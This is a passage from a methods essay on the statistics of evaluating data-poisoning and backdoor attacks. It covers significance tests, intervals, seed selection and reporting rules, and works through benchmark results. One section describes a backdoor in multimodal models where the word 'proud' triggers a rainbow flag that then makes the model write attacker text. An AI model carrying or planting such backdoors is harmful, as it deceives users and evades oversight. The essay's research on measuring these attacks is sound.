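McNemar's test uses only the targets on which the attacks disagree, meaning that one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose A succeeds on 80 of 100 targets and B on 70 of the same 100. If A succeeds wherever B does and on ten more targets, all ten disagreements favour A and the p-value is 0.002. If A alone succeeds on 24 targets and B alone on 14, the totals are the same but the p-value is about 0.14. The number of targets needed also depends on how often the attacks disagree. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% with 80% power takes about 290 targets if the attacks' results are unrelated, but about 150 if they disagree on only 20% of targets.

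A **permutation test** compares two methods' percentages, as Fisher's test compares their numbers of successes. It reassigns the labels "A" and "B" across all the runs in every possible way and recalculates the difference in means each time. The p-value is the fraction of these differences that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 2/252, or about 0.008. With three runs per method, the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

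A **sign-flip test** is the paired version. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test considers all $2^n$ ways of assigning signs to the differences from $n$ pairs. Suppose A beats B by 6, 9, 4, 12 and 7 points on five triggers. Only the all-positive and all-negative assignments are this extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the differences are. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

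A paired t-test on the same five differences gives a p-value of about 0.005. This value is lower because the test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and five differences are too few to check this. The assumption is most doubtful for attacks that sometimes fail completely.

Comparing small groups of runs can show a significant difference between two identical algorithms. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five seeds and found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031, although both groups ran the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and found an average p-value of 0.0016 in a t-test over the course of training. A permutation test on the ten final scores could not have given a p-value below 0.008.

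Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, did so just over 5% of the time. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

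### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't tell the reader how large the difference might be, so a comparison also needs an interval. For percentages, the t-test supplies one. In the example with five triggers, it runs from 3.8 to 11.4 points. For successes and failures in separate trials, the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works for rates such as 70% and 80%, but has the same faults near 0% and 100% as the textbook interval for a single rate. A better method there combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates:

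$$d - \sqrt{(\hat{p}_A - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \hat{p}_B)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad d + \sqrt{(u_A - \hat{p}_A)^2 + (\hat{p}_B - l_B)^2},$$

where $d = \hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B$, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of each Wilson interval. For eight successes in 100 trials against one in 100, it gives a difference of 1 to 14 points.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different measure, the probability that A beats B in a single pair of runs. They call A better if the interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a false positive rate of about 5%. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and had a false positive rate of about 10%. Comparing averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, because their simulated rule required a gap of two standard deviations, which is typical of published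 improvements.

Comparing pairs of runs suits backdoors, where every run has its own ASR, but not targeted poisoning, where each run either succeeds or fails and most pairs are tied. Even counting each tie as half a win, an attack with an 80% success rate beats one with a 70% rate only 55% of the time. Reaching 75% would require a gap of 50 percentage points between the two success rates.

### Does a published ranking hold up?

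The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues ranks six attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They crafted 100 sets of poisons for each attack and tested each set on three types of network. The table gives the number of successes out of 100 for each type of network and the average they report.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Total of 300 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
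| Witches' Brew | 45 | 25 | 8 | 78 | 26.00% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2.33% |
| Feature collision | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.33% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00% |
| Convex polytope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67% |

The hidden trigger backdoor ranks second because of an apparent error. Its three results add up to five successes, a rate of 1.67%, but the reported average of 2.67% would require eight, so either the average or one of the results must be wrong. The online leaderboard of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues has the same mismatch, and Geiping and colleagues copied it into their table. If five is right, the attack should rank below Bullseye Polytope.

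Even without the error, the results would not show which of these two attacks is better. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.77 for seven successes against five, and 1.00 for seven against eight. The largest gap among the five weaker attacks, seven against two, has a p-value of 0.18. If all five were equally effective, totals as uneven as these would occur nearly half the time. The data do show that the weak attacks have similar success rates. With five successes counted for the hidden trigger backdoor, the interval for the difference between Bullseye Polytope and that attack runs from about −2 to 3 percentage points.

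These calculations treat the 300 results as independent, although each set of poisons contributes three. In the worst case, the three results from each set would always agree, and the 300 results would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. Witches' Brew would still lead Bullseye Polytope by 23.7 percentage points with a standard error of 4.6, so its average lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On VGG11 alone, Witches' Brew succeeded eight times and feature collision three times, which does not clearly show that Witches' Brew is better (p = 0.21).

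McNemar's test would be more suitable than Fisher's because every attack in the benchmark faced the same targets. But it would need the result for each target, which the totals don't provide.

A statistical test cannot detect a misprint in the reported results. For one transfer-learning test on TinyImageNet, the paper gives feature collision a success rate of 2%, but the leaderboard gives it 32%. Both give Bullseye Polytope 10.5%, so it ranks above feature collision in the paper and below it on the leaderboard.

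### Choosing the best seed

These tests all assume that nobody chose the runs by their results. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and one team reports the best of 20 seeds while another reports its only run. The first team's number will be higher 20 times out of 21. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* found that it was not uncommon for papers to select their top few runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, notes that reporting a single run had become common in computer vision, where large models are expensive to train. A reader can't tell whether such a run was the first or the best of many.

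Bethard argues that researchers should optimise the seed like any other setting, because some language models are very sensitive to it. Like reporting the best run, optimising the seed is appropriate when the attacker controls the training, but not when the attacker only contributes poisoned data.

Tuning an attack on the seeds used to evaluate it causes a similar bias. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an attack, and each measured success rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The version with the highest measured rate will look, on average, about 11 points better than it is. Geiping and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by using separate seeds for tuning and evaluation, so the targets in the final evaluation had not influenced the attack's design.

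Adding runs until a difference becomes significant also produces false positives. If a team tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, it will find a difference between equally good attacks about 8% of the time. With five evenly spaced tests, the figure is about 14%. The team should fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated testing.

### Comparing many attacks at once

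Six attacks make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 15, or 0.0033. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but telling 70% from 80% would then take about 530 trials per attack instead of 290, and a sign-flip test would need at least ten pairs of runs.

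Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 15, the next with 0.05 / 14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A team can also reduce the number of tests by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Someone who proposes a new attack may need to compare it only with the five existing ones, which sets the Bonferroni threshold at 0.01.

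The number of positive results can be informative. If the prompt format had never mattered in the 60 comparisons by Gros and Gleave, about three intervals would have excluded zero by chance, but 30 did. The format must therefore matter in many of the comparisons, although a few of the 30 could be false positives.

Corrections for multiple comparisons become very strict when there are hundreds of competitors. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the winner is then somewhat arbitrary, since another choice of test set might have changed the order. They recommend highlighting every method that the data can't distinguish from the best one. Under this recommendation, Witches' Brew would be alone in first place in the from-scratch CIFAR-10 ranking, and the other five attacks would tie for second.

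## What do papers report, and what should a report contain?

Most papers on backdoor defences report an attack success rate, but a survey of 183 such papers did not count how many were based on repeated experiments. A major conference asks authors for error bars but lets them leave these out if repeating the experiments would take too many resources. A team that can do only a few runs can still write a useful report if it gives the result of every run and claims no more than those results support.

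### What the survey counted

Abad and colleagues read the backdoor-defence papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added two popular defences published elsewhere. For each paper they recorded, among other things, the datasets, models, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics, and whether the code was public. Their list has no entry for the number of runs or error bars, so we can't learn from the survey how often researchers repeat their experiments.

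Many papers leave out information that takes much less work to provide than a second run. Papers report an ASR for about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%. The clean accuracy matters because a defence can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model. When Abad and colleagues tested the defence AIBD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the average ASR was 0.1% and the average clean accuracy was 2.9%.

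They also found that many papers omit the ASR without the defence, so readers can't tell whether the defence had any effect. In their own experiments, two of the five attacks hardly worked on handwritten digits even without a defence, so a low ASR there wouldn't show that a defence worked.

They recommend running every evaluation several times and reporting three measures of spread: the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the runs) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They base this on a test with ten trials per defence, in which the ASR often fluctuated while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable.

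The advice to repeat runs is sound, but the coefficient of variation is a poor measure of variation in success rates. An attack with a mean ASR of 90% and a standard deviation of 9 points has a coefficient of 10%. Counting failures instead gives a mean of 10%, the same standard deviation and a coefficient of 90%. A defence that leaves an ASR of 1% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, although that much variation hardly matters.

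The ten-trial test covered a single combination of dataset, model, attack and poisoning rate, probably because more would have taken too long. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, so ten trials of each would have taken more than 1,700 days.

### What NeurIPS asks for

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist. On the checklist, authors state whether their paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. As of April 2026, the guidelines let authors answer yes if at least the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.

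They should also state:

- which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error

NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates. The poisoning benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues reports 100.00 ± 7.07%, a range that extends above 100%.

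This item doesn't cover the number of runs, but the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes it for both training and evaluation. Readers need that number even when they know that an error bar shows the standard error, because a 95% interval for a mean extends 4.3 standard errors to either side with three runs and about 2.0 with 30.

Authors can also answer no and give a reason. NeurIPS gives the amount of computation required as an example of a good reason, as NeurIPS (2022) did four years earlier. Answering no is generally not grounds for rejection. The answers are published with the paper.

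Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the longer rules and complains of "statistics creep" since 2023. He accepts that researchers should check whether a result is stable or wildly variable, and gives classifier training as an example of a stable one. Clean accuracy does seem to be stable, but the ASR often isn't. For Sleeper Agent, it had a standard deviation of 28 points between image classifiers.

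*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a blog post from the same month, asks what critics of the checklist would do instead, given that readers often can't tell what an error bar represents. It also warns that statistics can make weak evidence look rigorous. An attack success rate from a single trained model can look rigorous in this way if its error bar, computed over test prompts, is tiny.

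### When training again costs too much

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked models that produce both text and images. In one scenario, the word "proud" in a request makes the model draw a rainbow flag in the picture, and the flag then leads the model to write the attacker's text. On the model JanusPro, both parts of the attack worked for 90.3% of 1,000 triggered requests.

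They answered no to the question about error bars. They argue that 1,000 prompts already give a "stable empirical signal", that repeating all the poisoning experiments would be expensive, and that the results are consistent across models, scenarios and human ratings.

The 1,000 prompts give a precise rate for the one trained model, with a 95% Wilson interval of 88.3% to 92.0%. But the training seed was fixed at 0, so the interval doesn't show how much the rate would change with another seed.

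Cost is a serious objection to requiring repeated training. Their main experiments needed 36 poisoned models, each with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, and training each one five times would have meant 180 training runs. If reviewers insisted on that, few university groups could study such attacks. A first demonstration doesn't need repeated training either, since a single success shows that the attack is possible.

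Their argument from consistency also has some force. They trained 12 models for the joint attack on text and images, and the lowest success rate was 20.3%, compared with 0% for models fine-tuned on clean data. If the 12 were random draws, the Wilson interval for the share of trainings that reach at least 20% would start at 76%. The 12 were not random draws, and the 20% threshold comes from looking at the results. Still, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain why all 12 succeeded.

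Single training runs are much weaker evidence for small differences. Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary word with a Greek letter that looks like an "o" as triggers in the image-only version of the attack. The average success rate was 52.5% for the word and 57.8% for the Greek letter, and Braun and colleagues conclude that the Greek letter is slightly stronger. Each average covers 12 models, with 1,000 prompts per model. If all the prompts were independent trials of the attack, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 7 points.

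The 12 models of each kind can be paired by target picture, base model and attack method. The Greek letter did better in six pairs and the word in the other six. A paired t-interval over the 12 differences runs from −0.5 to 11.1 points. The Greek letter may well be stronger, but these experiments are not enough to show that it is.

One paper's abstract reports an average joint success rate of 63.1% for data poisoning against JanusPro. The rates in the three scenarios tested were 90.3%, 78.8% and 20.3%. The average summarises those three scenarios but is little help in predicting the rate in a fourth.

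A cheaper compromise would have been to repeat one scenario. Four extra trainings would have added a ninth to the number of models and given a first idea of how much the seed matters. The attacks in which the attacker controls the training took 10,000 steps instead of 50,000, so four repeats there would have needed fewer steps than one more data-poisoning run. (Each of those steps also runs a second model, so the saving is smaller than it looks.)

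The computation needed for repeated runs can't explain every missing error bar. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, propose a defence for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social platform. They ran every experiment five times but reported only the averages, and they answered no on the checklist, calling this a "reporting limitation". They could have calculated standard deviations from those same runs.

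The omission matters because their main result is an average ASR of 0.55%. If that average covers four datasets, four attacks and five runs, it summarises 80 results. The average would be the same if one run had an ASR of 44% and the other 79 had an ASR of zero, and a user of the defence would want to know about that one run.

### One report from eight triggers

Suppose a team draws eight random triggers, trains one model with each and tests every model on the same 1,000 triggered images. The ASRs, invented for this example, are 100, 99, 98, 97, 95, 71, 12 and 4%. A paper could summarise them in any of these ways:

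| Printed result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100% | Best run |
| 96% | Median |
| 72.0 ± 40.7% | Mean and standard deviation |
| 72.0 ± 14.4% | Mean and standard error |
| 72.0 ± 34.0% | Mean and 95% t-interval |

All five are arithmetically correct. A reader who saw only the first or second would think the attack nearly always works. The other three differ only in what the ± sign means, and a reader could easily mistake the 14.4 for the spread between triggers.

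The t-interval runs from 38% to 106%, which includes impossible rates because the results are far from a bell curve. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible part without making the rest more trustworthy. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that requires only independent runs with rates between 0% and 100%. It extends 48 points to either side of the mean, so it runs from 24% to 100% after being capped at the highest possible rate.

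The interval from the second lowest run to the second highest, 12% to 99%, is a 93% confidence interval for the median. No pair of runs gives exactly 95%, because the next wider interval, from the lowest run to the highest, has a confidence level above 99%. Five of the eight triggers have success rates above 90%, and the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 31% to 86%.

With so few runs, the interquartile range depends on the rule used to calculate quartiles. One common rule gives 42 points and another gives 57, because the lower quartile falls in the wide gaps between 12%, 71% and 95%.

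A paper could print this sentence:

> Across eight randomly drawn triggers with one training run each, the mean ASR was 72.0% (standard deviation 40.7 points) and the median was 96% (93% interval 12% to 99%). The ASR exceeded 90% for five of the eight triggers (95% Wilson interval for this proportion 31% to 86%).

The matching table row would be:

| Attack | Triggers × trainings | ASR of each run (%) | Mean (SD) | Median (93% interval) | Above 90% (95% interval) |
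|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 8 × 1 | 100, 99, 98, 97, 95, 71, 12, 4 | 72.0 (40.7) | 96 (12 to 99) | 5 of 8 (31% to 86%) |

The row doesn't use a ± sign, so readers don't have to guess what the sign means. If space is short, the list of eight results should be cut last, because readers can calculate everything else from it.

The team would probably want to know whether the two failures came from bad triggers or unlucky training runs. It could repeat the training with the same two triggers and new seeds. If they fail again, the triggers are the more likely cause. The new results belong on a separate line, since rerunning only the failures would bias the mean. If both triggers reached 97% on the second try and replaced the old results, the mean would rise from 72% to 94%.

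### What to include, and why

Most of the following fits into a table caption, a short paragraph on methods and a data file.

1. The estimand. In the example, it is the mean ASR over new triggers of the same kind and new trainings. Without this, a reader can't tell whether 72% describes one model or the attack method.
2. What the team redrew and what it kept fixed. The example redraws the trigger and the training seed, and keeps the target class, the poisoning rate, the type of network and the test images. The report should also describe the set from which the triggers came, because an attack that works with one kind of patch can fail with another.
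3. The number of runs at each level, here eight triggers, one training per trigger and 1,000 images per model. "8,000 tests" would be true but would suggest far more evidence than there is.
4. Every run's result, as a point in a plot or a number in a table. Two groups of results, one near 100% and one near zero, are obvious in a plot and invisible in a mean.
5. A main summary chosen before the results came in. A team that chooses afterwards can pick any figure from 72% to 100% in the example without telling a single lie. Other summaries can follow, as long as the reader knows which one came first.
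6. The kind of error bar and the method behind it. The ± in the example could be 41, 14 or 34 points. The method matters for proportions too, because the textbook interval from a small number of trials is usually too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found.
7. Failed runs, with the rule for leaving any out. If the team dropped the triggers at 12% and 4% because "the backdoor did not train properly", the mean would be 93.3%. Crashes and timeouts also belong in the report. Abad and colleagues leave a gap in their results where a defence failed to finish, which is better than an average over only the settings where it did.
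8. The attempt budget. This includes restarts, repeated requests and the number of models an attacker trains before choosing one. An attacker who could test all eight models in the example would have an attack that works 100% of the time.
9. The judge and its error rates. For one of the poisoned JanusPro models of Braun and colleagues, a classifier based on Google's Gemini found the target in 86% of the images, while only 67% of human ratings were a clear yes. They had checked the classifier by hand and found it more than 99% accurate, so a good score on a small check doesn't guarantee agreement on the real outputs. Part of the gap comes from their strict rule for the human ratings, which didn't count answers such as "key features match".
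10. Baselines. These are clean accuracy, the ASR of a model without a backdoor and, for a defence, the ASR without it.
11. Seeds and per-run data. A file with one row for each run and test image would have only 8,000 rows in the example. Others could use it to compare a new attack on the same triggers, or to catch an arithmetic error. About 80% of the papers in the survey come with code, but rerunning code costs far more than reading a file.

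### With only one to three runs

Some experiments, particularly those that train a large language model from scratch, are too expensive to repeat more than once or twice. The team should then leave out the standard deviation and print each result, which takes up no more room than a mean with an error bar. With three runs, even if the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the calculated value to more than six times that value.

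If an attack works in three out of three trainings, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of trainings in which it works runs from 29% to 100%. If it works in one out of one, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Both intervals are too wide to be useful for predicting whether the attack will work in the next training.

When training takes a lot of compute, each run should cover as much variation as possible. A team that can train three models should give each a new trigger, a new set of poisoned examples and a new seed, because redrawing the first two takes little compute compared with training. The team could also plant several triggers with different targets in a single model. The results would not be independent, because the triggers would share one training run and might interfere with each other, but the team could still see whether any of them failed.

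The team can freely vary anything that doesn't require training. It can move the trigger within the test inputs, reword the requests, sample several answers to each request, or score the answers with a second judge. Large differences in the results are worth reporting, while small ones only show that these particular choices matter little for this model.

Smaller models can help to estimate the spread. A single result on a large model is much more believable if ten small models poisoned in the same way have ASRs within two points of each other than if their ASRs range from 10% to 95%. This assumes that large and small models vary by similar amounts, which nobody can check with one large model. Repeating the experiment at two small sizes gives some evidence, because if the spread changes a lot between them, it will probably be different at the large size too.

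The remaining remedy is to claim less. A single training run is enough to support a precise statement such as "This model produced the target for 903 of 1,000 requests; we trained it once". Claiming that "the attack succeeds 90% of the time" requires many runs, as does claiming that "our attack beats theirs", unless the gap is very large.

How much one run can prove also depends on the claim. A single model with a working backdoor disproves the claim that a defence always works. People who propose a defence usually need more runs than people who break it, because one model without a working backdoor doesn't show how often the defence would fail.
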